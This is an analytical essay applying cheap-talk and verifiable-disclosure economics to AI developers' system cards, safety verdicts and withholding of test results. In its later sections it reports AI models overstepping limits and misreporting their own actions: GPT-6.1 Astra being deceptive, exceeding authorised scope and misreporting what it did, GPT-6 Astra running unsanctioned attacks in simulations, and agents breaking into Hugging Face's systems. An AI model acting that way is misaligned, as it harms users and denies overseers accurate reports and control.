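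A reader who doesn't understand the game, however, might take "low" to mean the bottom third of the scale and choose restrictions of 0.167, which are too light on average. Advice to read system cards more sceptically could help this reader, but not one who already discounts them correctly, because no reader can recover information that the message doesn't contain.

### Why the developer would gain from a commitment to precision

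On average, the developer doesn't benefit from keeping the reader uncertain. The reader always matches the restrictions to the expected danger level, and those expectations average out to the true mean, so the reader's average response is 0.5 in every equilibrium. Coarse messages therefore make the restrictions fit the danger less well without making them lighter overall.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that, before the developer learns θ, its expected loss equals the reader's expected squared error plus b². With a bias of 0.05, the loss is about 0.086 with babbling, 0.018 with three messages and 0.0025 with full disclosure. A developer that could commit in advance to reporting the exact danger level would cut its expected loss by more than 85 percent relative to the three-message case.

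But the promise has to bind the developer before it sees the result. If the developer merely announces that it will report truthfully, and then finds that its model is at 0.6, it will again want to report 0.55, and the reader knows this.

This is perhaps the most useful finding for designing disclosure rules, because it means a rule forcing developers to be precise could benefit them too. Individual developers might still oppose the rule after testing their models. For instance, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.25 and gets 0.267 by saying "low", so exact disclosure would leave it slightly worse off.

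The result also depends on what the developer cares about. Suppose it cares only about whether it can release the model, and the regulator allows a release if the expected danger is 0.4 or less. Under full disclosure, 40 percent of models pass. If the developer could commit to revealing only whether the danger level is below 0.8, the average danger in that group would be 0.4, and 80 percent of models would pass. This developer would want to commit to the coarse report because it would get models with danger levels between 0.4 and 0.8 approved.

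### Coarse messages and blurred ones

The theory explains why messages are coarse, but not why their wording is vague. In the three-message equilibrium, "medium" has exact boundaries, at 0.533 and 0.867, and both sides know them. The game doesn't include readers who disagree about what "moderate" means. Hedges have no role either, because the developer knows θ exactly.

The choice of words doesn't matter as long as both sides understand the code. Dean notes that the sender could use the names of football teams instead. Silence could also be one of the messages.

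A coarse message can look precise. In one version of Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium, the sender picks a number at random from the range that contains the truth. A developer at 0.6 might then report "0.71", and a reader who knew how the developer chose the number would conclude only that the danger level was between 0.533 and 0.867. A report with several decimal places can be as uninformative as a choice among three categories, because what a reader learns depends on how many danger levels could have led the developer to write the same thing.

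Cheap talk therefore explains at most part of why developers used words like "significant" in these reports without defining them. A conflict of interest could explain why a developer doesn't say whether AI is speeding up its research by a factor of 1.2 or 1.9. It doesn't explain why the developer avoids saying "less than double", which would be coarse but clear.

Whether a biased sender's advice is coarse may depend on how simple the decision is. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied advice on a decision with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They identified an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the sender would have chosen itself. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the outcomes are inefficient and favour the receiver. A developer advising a government on a complicated set of safeguards might therefore give specific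 but biased advice that the government follows. In that case, the vagueness of the advice would be a poor measure of the conflict of interest.

### When errors in communication help

One extension of the theory comes closer to modeling vagueness. Blume and colleagues added a small chance that the reader unknowingly receives a random message instead of the one the sender chose. Surprisingly, a little of this noise almost always allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

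They credit the idea to the economist Roger Myerson, who imagined sending a message by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver doesn't know whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt softens the receiver's reaction to silence, and can allow honest communication that a perfectly reliable messenger would prevent.

Blume and colleagues worked through an example with a bias of 0.1. Their sender wants a higher response than the receiver does, so the dividing points given here are reversed to fit a developer that wants lighter restrictions. Without noise, the best equilibrium has two messages, divided at 0.7. With a 1 in 126 chance of error, an equilibrium can have three messages, divided at 0.68 and 0.96.

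Developers in each of the two lower ranges send one particular message. Those in the top range pick at random from all the other messages, so a garbled message almost certainly looks like one of theirs. Such a message has a one in six chance of being an error, so the reader responds with restrictions of 0.90 instead of 0.98. This milder response makes developers in the top range willing to identify themselves. A developer at 0.96 wants 0.86, which is halfway between 0.90 and the 0.82 it would get by claiming to be in the middle range.

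The reader's expected squared error falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer categories would have reduced it by 0.0028 on their own, but the errors and the reader's uncertainty about them cancel about two-thirds of that gain.

Noise matters more when the bias is large. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, noise lets some information through, while ordinary cheap talk allows only babbling. The lowest expected squared error achievable with noise or a neutral mediator is b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.25 this is 0.0625, a quarter less than with babbling. At 0.05 it is 0.0158, almost the same as the 0.0159 achieved with the three plain messages.

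Blume and colleagues mention vague words as one source of misunderstanding, so vagueness could in principle act as helpful noise. They also consider a version in which some messages are more error-prone than others, which is a bit like letting the developer choose between clear and vague wording. Noise can still help there if some messages are reliable enough. But the garbling in both versions is completely random, whereas readers who disagree about whether a "moderate" ability includes a score of 45 percent will rarely take it to mean 99 percent. These results are therefore weak grounds for defending the wording of system cards, particularly when the possible gain is so small at low levels of bias.

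### Stein's explanation of the Federal Reserve's vagueness

*Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) used cheap talk to explain the US Federal Reserve's imprecise language. The Fed wants to influence what people expect of its future policy, so people can't trust an exact statement of its goals. Stein argued that the Fed can still communicate credibly by giving ranges.

Conlon, in *Can the government talk cheap?*, describes how the conflict arises. The Fed has a private exchange-rate target, T, and a publicly known interest-rate target. It can adjust only the future money supply, so it compromises by planning a change half as large as the exchange-rate target alone would require. But today's exchange rate depends on the future money supply people expect. To get the exchange rate it wants now, the Fed needs people to believe that its target is 2T.

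Here the bias grows with the target instead of staying fixed. The same indifference condition at each boundary gives the rule a(i+1) = 6a(i) − a(i−1), where the a's are the boundaries between ranges. Starting from zero, each range is five to six times as wide as the one before it. The Fed can therefore be specific about a small target but only rough about a large one. Stein explains that the Fed doesn't cheat because "it has to tell big lies, rather than small ones", and a big lie would move expectations too far.

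*Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich 1995), a Cleveland Fed article, applied the argument to a bank regulator. The regulator knows how much risk it wants a bank to take, and the bank prefers slightly more. With a bias of 1/24, the regulator can credibly announce a low, medium or high preferred risk, with boundaries at 1/2 and 5/6. The boundaries come from the same formula as the developer's categories, but here the regulator sends the message.

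At the time, a leading congressman wanted the Fed to videotape its policy meetings. Haubrich predicted that the tapes would most likely be as vague as the official statements, because taping would not change anyone's incentives. He thought precision required bringing the two sides' interests closer or finding a credible way to commit. If he was right, requiring AI developers to publish longer system cards could likewise produce vague disclosures.

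#### Conlon's objection

Conlon doubted that the Fed could keep to a fixed set of ranges. The same objection applies to the developer at 0.6, which gets restrictions of 0.70 by saying "medium" but would like 0.55. It could say "medium, but towards the lower end". If the reader then eased the restrictions even slightly, many other developers in the medium range would say the same, and the categories would break down.

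The equilibrium survives if the reader ignores such refinements. The MIT lecturer makes the standard assumption that the reader treats any unexpected message as one of the expected ones, so the developer gains nothing by sending it. This is logically consistent, but Conlon thought it implausible that a tiny change in an announcement would have either no effect or a very large one. Haubrich adds that the problem gets worse with a large audience, because different people's abrupt reactions average out into a smooth response that the sender can exploit. He concluded that cheap talk was an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for imprecise announcements.

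Conlon's objection is strong when readers can adjust their response by any amount. He accepted that cheap talk is often more plausible when the choices are naturally separate, as when a regulator either approves a release or blocks it. Safety frameworks with a few fixed levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, might also make it easier for readers to ignore finer distinctions.

#### Other explanations for the same vagueness

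Stein showed that a conflict of interest could produce the Fed's imprecision, but not that it did. Later researchers have proposed other causes. In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) model a Fed whose forecasts are uncertain and a public that may misjudge how uncertain the Fed is. This mismatch leads the Fed to be deliberately imprecise, and to be more precise when it is more confident. They found that the model largely fit the text of internal Fed documents and newspapers, except that the Fed responded less to its reputation than the model implied.

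Precise statements may also have undesirable effects even when people believe them. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets over three decades of Fed announcements. When the Fed's guidance was more precise, markets reacted more strongly to news. A central bank that wanted calm markets might therefore choose to be vague even if it did not want to mislead anyone.

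## Whether a system card fits the model's assumptions

The cheap-talk model applies only where messages are free, nobody can check them and the sender can't commit in advance to a rule for sending them. Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by the last two conditions. Economists use disclosure models where the receiver can verify what the sender shows, and "Bayesian persuasion" models where the sender can commit fully. Crawford and Sobel also assumed one reader, one quantity and a moderate bias that both sides know. A system card meets some of these conditions much better than others, and often meets a condition in only part of its text.

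### Whether the messages are free

Writing "low" instead of "moderate" has no direct cost to a developer. In the model, any restrictions that follow are part of the reader's response, not a cost of the message. A penalty for making a false statement would be a cost of the message.

In a lecture on corporate disclosure, Kevin Smith of Stanford University argues that firms can rarely distort their public statements without risking a lawsuit. But a plaintiff must prove they acted on the statement and lost money. An investor who had already discounted the firm's optimism was not misled and has no case. Vague wording is also hard to prove false. A developer that measures 85 percent and reports 71 has made a false statement, while one that writes "moderate ability" probably hasn't.

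Issuing a warning can disrupt a developer's own work. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paired its August statement that it could not rule out the Critical level with a pause in internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause made the warning more believable than words alone would have. Reporting that a model is below a threshold causes no such disruption, so the cheap-talk assumption fits reassuring verdicts fairly well and warnings badly. The disruption also gives developers another reason to avoid warnings.

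### What an outsider can check

The assumption that nobody can check a message is false for part of almost any system card. If a developer reports a released model's score on a public test, other people can rerun the test.

| Content of the card | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Score of a released model on a public test | Rerun the test |
| Score on a private test | Nothing without the questions |
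| Result from an unreleased or "helpful-only" model | Nothing without access to that model |
| Comparison with a retired model | Nothing once the developer has withdrawn it |
| Ratings by experts or staff | Nothing without the raters' answers |
| Elicitation effort | Show that it was too weak, by getting a higher score |
| Strength of safeguards | Show that they fail, by getting round them |
| Step from scores to verdict | Check the reasoning, if the developer states its rule |

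Checks on elicitation and safeguards can reveal failures but can't rule them out. METR could show that Anthropic had underestimated an older Claude model by getting a higher score from it. If METR had got the same score, both testers might still have underestimated the model.

Past model announcements fit this sorting. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) found that developers' specific claims about benchmark scores were almost always correct, while their headline claims often misled. For instance, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, but it had let GPT-4o reason step by step and had not done the same for the comparison models. Tested the same way as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent.

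Chan's biology example is about how a developer draws a conclusion from its results. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the task into five parts. It treated the parts as unrelated tests and applied a statistical correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter. With that correction, it reported no significant effect. Chan objected that the parts belonged to a single task, and that adding them together gave a significant improvement for people with some expertise.

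The cheap-talk model therefore fits most of the verdicts in a system card well, but it fits the public scores poorly. A regulator is likely to care most about the verdicts.

### Whether the developer can commit

A safety framework is supposed to bind the developer before it sees the results, but the developer writes the framework, interprets it and can change it, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Commitment is a matter of degree. In an experiment that Frechette presented, senders first choose a rule for their messages, then learn the facts and may secretly revise the rule. There is a known probability that the original rule applies despite any revision. If that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk, and if it is one, the sender is fully committed. A framework with vague thresholds is closer to cheap talk than one with numerical thresholds.

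Reputation might replace a formal commitment, since developers release models every few months and readers could ignore a company that had misled them. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies an adviser who repeatedly advises the same decision-maker. Such threats can in theory produce the decision-maker's ideal outcome, but no outcome close to the ideal survives if the two can renegotiate. A regulator that had stopped listening to a developer would lose information too, so both would be tempted to start over. The outcomes that do survive are compromises between the two sides.

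A company can also assign the judgment to a separate body, as OpenAI does with its Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the leadership may reject. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. Raising that probability can help the receiver, because a less trusted sender may have to commission a more revealing study to be believed. This hardly justifies weak internal review, since the result requires readers to know how often the sender interferes, and outsiders can't see how often OpenAI's leadership overrules the group. For now, "no commitment" is a reasonable approximation for the biology verdicts but somewhat too pessimistic for tests with a threshold fixed in advance.

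### What sets the bias

Smith splits the sender's aims into a wish for a favourable response and a wish for an accurate one. This gives the bias a concrete meaning. Suppose that a developer loses *r* for each unit of restriction, and also loses *w* times the squared error when the restrictions don't match the danger. It then tries to minimise

w(a − θ)² + ra

The restrictions it likes best are θ − r/(2w), so its bias is

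b = r/(2w)

The developer loses *r* from a complete ban and *w* from the worst possible mismatch. With a bias of 0.05, the developer considers the worst mismatch ten times as bad as a ban. At 0.25, where informative messages become impossible in the basic model, it considers the mismatch only twice as bad.

Lost revenue and competition increase *r*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users responded to an OpenAI delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that trailing companies have huge incentives to rush out their own models. A company about to sell shares also has more to lose from a delay, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) described the two leaders' different approaches to slowing down while both prepared for expected stock market listings.

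Fear of causing harm and fear of losing the public's trust both increase *w*. Jackson thinks that many people working on AI believe it is dangerous. Liability could raise or lower *w*. The prospect of paying for a catastrophe makes a developer want adequate restrictions, but a written admission of danger could be used against the developer in court.

These forces differ between companies and change from month to month, so readers are unlikely to know *b* precisely. It is easier to investigate whether *b* is moderate, because developers sometimes give up money for safety.

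### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that it was due in October in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reported that it would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

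OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for staying within its authorised scope and the other for reporting its own actions.

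A company that wanted the lightest possible restrictions at every danger level would have released the model. OpenAI's bias therefore seems bounded, at least for this kind of danger. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to stir up interest, but also saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. The announcement also came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's developer conference.

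Still, OpenAI sacrificed less than it might seem. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it gave up one release but not all the work behind it. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product, and these faults would have hurt OpenAI's customers directly. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who never bought anything from OpenAI, so the bias could easily be larger for biology than for misbehaviour by the model.

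The basic model predicts that developers can be fairly precise about bad news, but "didn't quite meet the bar" is bad news that gives readers neither the bar nor the score. The wording fits better with Smith's result that a yes-or-no decision leaves much more room for communication than a choice of how much to restrict a model. Suppose that readers want to block every model with a danger level above 0.5, while a developer with bias *b* wants to block only those above 0.5 + *b*. The developer can say "release" below its line and "shelve" above it, and readers do best to go along as long as *b* is below 0.5. At a bias of 0.2, the developer recommends releasing models up to 0.7. The average danger in that group is 0.35, so readers agree. They learn which side of the developer's line a model is on, but that line is higher than the one they would choose.

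### If the developer always wants to look safer

GPT-6.1 Astra is one case from one company. If another developer cared only about avoiding restrictions (*w* = 0), it would always send the most reassuring message, so nothing it wrote about a single danger level could change the reader's response.

The developer could still reveal information that doesn't affect the reader's response. In Smith's example, the developer uses one word when the danger level is near either end of the scale and another when it is near the middle. The danger level averages 0.5 in both cases, so a reader who sets restrictions equal to the average chooses 0.5 either way.

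*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the general rule that every message the sender uses must give it the same payoff. The paper also shows that such a sender gains credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative. Its example of a think tank advising a lawmaker is easy to adapt to AI. A developer has a large model and a small one. Exactly one of them is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. The developer earns 2 if the regulator licenses the large model, 1 if it licenses the small one and 0 if it licenses neither. The regulator licenses a model only if it is at least three-quarters sure that the model is safe.

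If the regulator trusted every recommendation, the developer would always recommend the large model, which it prefers. In the equilibrium, the developer recommends the large model whenever that model is safe and one-third of the time when it isn't. This recommendation is right three-quarters of the time, which leaves the regulator indifferent about following it, and the regulator does so half the time. Recommending the large model is therefore worth 1 to the developer on average. The developer recommends the small model only when that model is safe, so this recommendation is more reliable. The regulator always follows it, and it is also worth 1 to the developer.

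### Whether comparisons are more credible

System cards cover several dangers, so even a developer with a fixed motive can say something credible by comparing them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) that a sender that always wants the same thing can make believable comparisons, because a comparison that helps it on one dimension hurts it on another.

Suppose readers estimate a model's danger in biology and in cybersecurity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and initially consider all values equally likely and the two dangers independent. The developer wants both estimates to be low and cares about them equally. If it truthfully names the greater danger, readers estimate that one at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The estimates add up to 1 whichever danger it names, so it gains nothing by lying.

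Now suppose that a rise in the biology estimate costs it four times as much as an equal rise in the cyber estimate. (Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the same weights for a news network that exaggerates two political scandals.) The developer would like to name cybersecurity every time, so a simple ranking is no longer credible. But a message can still work if readers adjust for the slant:

| Danger the developer plays up | Biology estimate | Cyber estimate | Developer's weighted total |
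|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.50 |
| Biology | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.50 |

When the developer plays up biology, readers raise their biology estimate only slightly and lower their cyber estimate sharply. The weighted total is still 2.50, as it was before the developer said anything. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a sender whose losses add up in this way can reveal almost everything about the dangers except that total. A developer could therefore rank its model's dangers quite credibly without telling readers anything about the overall danger, weighted by what the developer stands to lose.

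The method also depends on readers knowing the weights. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that it still works under some uncertainty about the sender's motives, for example if unusual motives are rare enough. But Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that if the sender's preferences are independent of the receiver's, small private quirks in the sender's preferences generally make persuasion impossible.

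A developer's claim that one of its models is less capable than another has some credibility if it sells both under similar restrictions, because the claim makes one look safer but the other more dangerous. The claim is much less credible if the developer has retired the other model or already limits it to vetted customers, because making that model look dangerous would then do the developer little harm.

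In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI wrote that the model was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. OpenAI wants customers to move to its newest model, so it loses little by making the old one look worse. The claim needs support from tests, and OpenAI cited its own offline tests and both internal and external attempts to break the safeguards. Outsiders can make their own attempts while both models are available, but they can't repeat all the testing OpenAI cited.

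OpenAI sacrificed a release when Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, but the statement also made GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale, look better. Even a true comparison can leave readers with too good an opinion of the other model. On the same day, as Jackson reported, Britain's AI Security Institute published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

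### Investors and regulators read the same card

Crawford and Sobel's model has a single reader, whereas a developer publishes one system card for several audiences that may want opposite things. Investors tend to reward signs of great capability, while regulators may respond to the same signs with restrictions. Regulators can also now respond more severely. In August, the European Union gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

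*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) reduces the problem to two possible facts and two listeners. For AI disclosures, the two facts could be that a model is strong, meaning both capable and dangerous, or that it is weak. The listeners could be investors, who decide whether to put in more money, and a regulator, who decides whether to impose restrictions. The invented numbers in the table show how much the developer gains when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite, so a negative number means the developer has a reason to lie to that audience. An honest message is possible only if neither number in its row is negative.

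| Case | Audience | Model is strong | Model is weak | Honest message possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, in private | +3 | −1 | No |
| A | Regulator, in private | −2 | +2 | No |
| A | Both, in public | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| B | Investors, in private | +3 | −3 | No |
| B | Regulator, in private | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| B | Both, in public | +4 | −2 | No |

In case A, the developer would privately tell investors that any model was strong and tell the regulator that any model was weak. It can't do both in public. With a strong model, it accepts the restrictions to get the investment, and with a weak one, it gives up some investment to avoid them. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". In case B, which they call "subversion", the developer would be honest with the regulator in private, perhaps because the regulator helps it with security, but would exaggerate a weak model's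 abilities in public to impress investors.

Case A works because investors reward a strong model more than a weak one presented as strong, perhaps because they expect to find out the truth. If the investment gained and the restrictions suffered depended only on how strong the model appeared, the two public totals would be equal and opposite, and honesty would fail unless the investment and restrictions exactly offset each other.

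Even when an honest public message is possible, the developer may prefer to be vague. Suppose that without clear information, investors assume the model is strong and the regulator assumes it is weak. In case A, a developer with a strong model gets 3 by staying vague and 1 by being honest, while a developer with a weak model gets 2 by staying vague and 1 by being honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for a promotion, who says nothing so that both will stay. A developer could similarly use vague wording to keep investors hopeful and regulators calm.

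The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how one fact can serve both audiences. OpenAI welcomed customers to "the AGI era" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people) and designated the model its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Legitimate customers will pay for skill in cybersecurity, so a developer can profit from admitting that its model has it. Skill in making biological weapons has a far smaller market. This may be one reason OpenAI's verdicts are clearer on cyber than on biology, though the difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability would have the same effect.

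If investors start to fear restrictions, they will punish signs of danger as well, and the developer will want to look safe to everyone. Disclosure to two audiences can also remain imprecise. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a firm wants investors to think that demand is high and a competitor to think that it is low. The firm can tell neither of them anything useful in private, but it can publicly give only a range for demand, much as in Crawford and Sobel's game. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) adds a third possible fact to Farrell and Gibbons's model and finds cases where private messages are informative but no public message is credible.

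The assumption of a single reader probably fits system cards worst. We can't tell in which direction a developer would distort its card unless we know which audience matters most to it.

### Measuring the bias

Nobody has yet estimated *b* for an AI developer. There is no agreed scale for danger, and outsiders rarely learn what restrictions a company privately thinks are right. A single release decision also depends on several dangers and on commercial considerations unrelated to safety.

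Release decisions could still put rough limits on *b*. Suppose that readers would block any model with a danger level above *c*. The developer would stop at *c* + *b*, so if it freely releases a model at danger level θ, *b* is at least θ − *c*, and if it shelves the model, *b* is at most θ − *c*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are a natural pair to compare. If OpenAI published both models' scores on the two evaluations that it cited, outsiders could estimate where its line was, and a regulator that had named its own cutoff could compare that cutoff with OpenAI's line. The estimate would be rough, because the models also differed in how much money they could earn.

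Pauses are another source of data. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Comparing the cost of the idle computers and delayed sales with the reduction in risk OpenAI expected would help show how it trades cost against risk.

A more direct method would be to give a regulator all of the developer's evidence and have each side write down the restrictions it wants before seeing the other's answer. If the developer answered honestly, the average gap over several models would estimate *b*. If the answers could affect the decision, the developer would have a reason to ask for lighter restrictions than it wanted, so the exercise would work best on models whose restrictions were already settled.

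## Withholding evidence that could be checked

Outsiders can rerun a public test on a released model, so the developer has little room to invent the score, but it can still leave the score out. Economists use the term "hard evidence" for information that a sender can withhold but can't fake. The main strategic alternative to the cheap-talk explanation is that developers have a good deal of hard evidence and choose what to show.

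Withholding may not work, because readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as little as it likes, but it can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If a box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

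### How silence unravels

Suppose a test sorts AI models into five equally common safety grades, from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest). Each developer knows its own model's grade and can either publish it or stay silent. It wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. If nobody could check the grade, the developer could tell readers nothing useful about it, but the outcome is very different when the grade can be checked.

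| Grades that stay silent | Reader's estimate of a silent developer | Grades that would gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | None |

If every developer stays silent, readers can only assume the average grade, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers now know that a silent developer has at most a 3, and their estimate falls to 2. That gives developers with a 3 a reason to publish, and once they do, those with a 2 have the same reason. In the end only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers assume that any silent developer has a 1. This process is called unraveling, and it doesn't have to happen over time, because developers and readers can work through all the steps before anyone publishes.

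Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman or regulated firm that can conceal any of its data but can't misreport them. If the buyer or regulator can tell that something is missing, its best policy is extreme scepticism, and the salesman or firm does best to disclose everything. Otherwise, the salesman or firm reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

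That second case can be very misleading. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests whose danger scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes only the three lowest. Those three can be expected to average about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for all ten. Each published score is true, and anyone who reruns the three tests will confirm it, so readers also need to know that the developer ran ten.

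Grossman's reasoning also changes how a reader should interpret a range. Suppose a developer writes that its model scored between 40 and 80 percent on a virology test, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. Under cheap talk, the reader's best guess is near the middle. But if the developer could have proved the exact score, a sceptical reader should assume 80, because a developer whose model scored lower, such as 71, would have proved it.

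Unraveling works only for statements that someone can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because "best" is undefined. "Moderate ability in virology" can't be checked for the same reason. Unraveling might lead developers to disclose their scores, but it wouldn't make their verdicts clearer.

Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist that would never see its customers again, and still found that it would disclose fully. If he was right, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying where claims are easy to check. But something must be preventing full disclosure, because developers' reports from 2025 fall short of it. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each left out details about their biology tests of a kind that a competitor had published.

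### When publication is costly

Developers may withhold evidence because disclosing it costs too much. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* simplifies Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a firm pays a fixed cost, *c*, whenever it discloses. In the AI version, a system's safety is one minus its danger level and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The developer wants the reader's estimate of safety to be high, and *c* is in the same units as that estimate.

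Developers with safe models publish and those with dangerous ones don't. Let *T* be the dividing line. A developer exactly at *T* gets an estimate of *T* by publishing, minus the cost. If it stays silent, readers place it at the average of all silent developers, which is T/2. It is indifferent when

T − c = T/2

so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers with safety below 0.2 stay silent, and readers correctly put them at 0.1 on average. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes.

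AI developers face costs like these. Publishing test questions creates security risks, and describing a developer's methods could help its rivals. Smith notes that economists often criticise the model for assuming that the cost is the same whatever the news. The criticism applies here because a list of the dangerous tasks an AI system can do is more useful to an attacker when the system does them well. Developers with the worst results may therefore be best able to justify withholding them.

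Developers may also withhold good news when disclosing it would hurt them. A developer that finds an unusually effective way to block misuse might not explain the method because competitors would copy it. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news provokes another party to harm the firm, so the firm may disclose only moderate results. A developer could face this problem with its capability scores if a high score would alarm regulators and a low one would disappoint investors.

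A developer that faces a cost *c* to publish its evidence would prefer to commit to never publishing. Publishing doesn't raise the reader's average estimate, which is 0.5 under any policy. If *c* is 0.1, the developer incurs the cost 80 percent of the time and loses 0.08 on average. But in the basic cheap-talk model, the developer would gain from committing to precision. Whether a company favors a disclosure rule before it tests its model could therefore depend on which problem it has. The public might still benefit from disclosure that the company considers a waste.

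The drawbacks of disclosure are a much better explanation for withholding test questions about pathogens than for the other omissions Reed and colleagues found, such as missing confidence intervals. Stating in advance what score would change the verdict does have a different kind of drawback, since it could commit the developer to a delay it would rather avoid.

### When readers don't know whether a result exists

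Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. His model drops the assumption that everyone knows the manager has something to disclose. A manager with no information can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can therefore stay silent and pass for sellers with no news.

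Suppose the developer has a test result with probability *p*. Publishing is free, and the safety level is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A developer with a result hides it if the safety level is below some value *x*.

Readers who see nothing have to consider both possibilities. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the model's expected safety is ½. With probability *px* there is a result and the developer is hiding it, in which case the expected safety is x/2. The reader's estimate is the weighted average of the two:

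[(1 − p) × ½ + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

A developer whose result is exactly *x* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *x*. Rearranging gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a result exists (p) | Safety levels hidden | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
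|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.80 | Below 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When readers think there is a 50 percent chance that the developer ran the test, the developer can hide the worst 41 percent of results. Readers then treat a model with a safety level of 0 as if its level were 0.41. If readers are 99 percent sure that the developer ran the test, it can still hide the worst 9 percent, which are the results a regulator would most want to see.

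This hurts developers that really have no result. At a *p* of 0.8, readers estimate an untested model's safety at 0.31, although its expected safety is 0.5. They can't easily tell a small company that couldn't afford the test from a large one that ran it and withheld an unfavorable result.

In this model, a developer can stay silent because outsiders are unsure which tests it ran. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye considered investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds. For AI, anything that settles whether a test took place, including a full list of the tests run, would have a similar effect.

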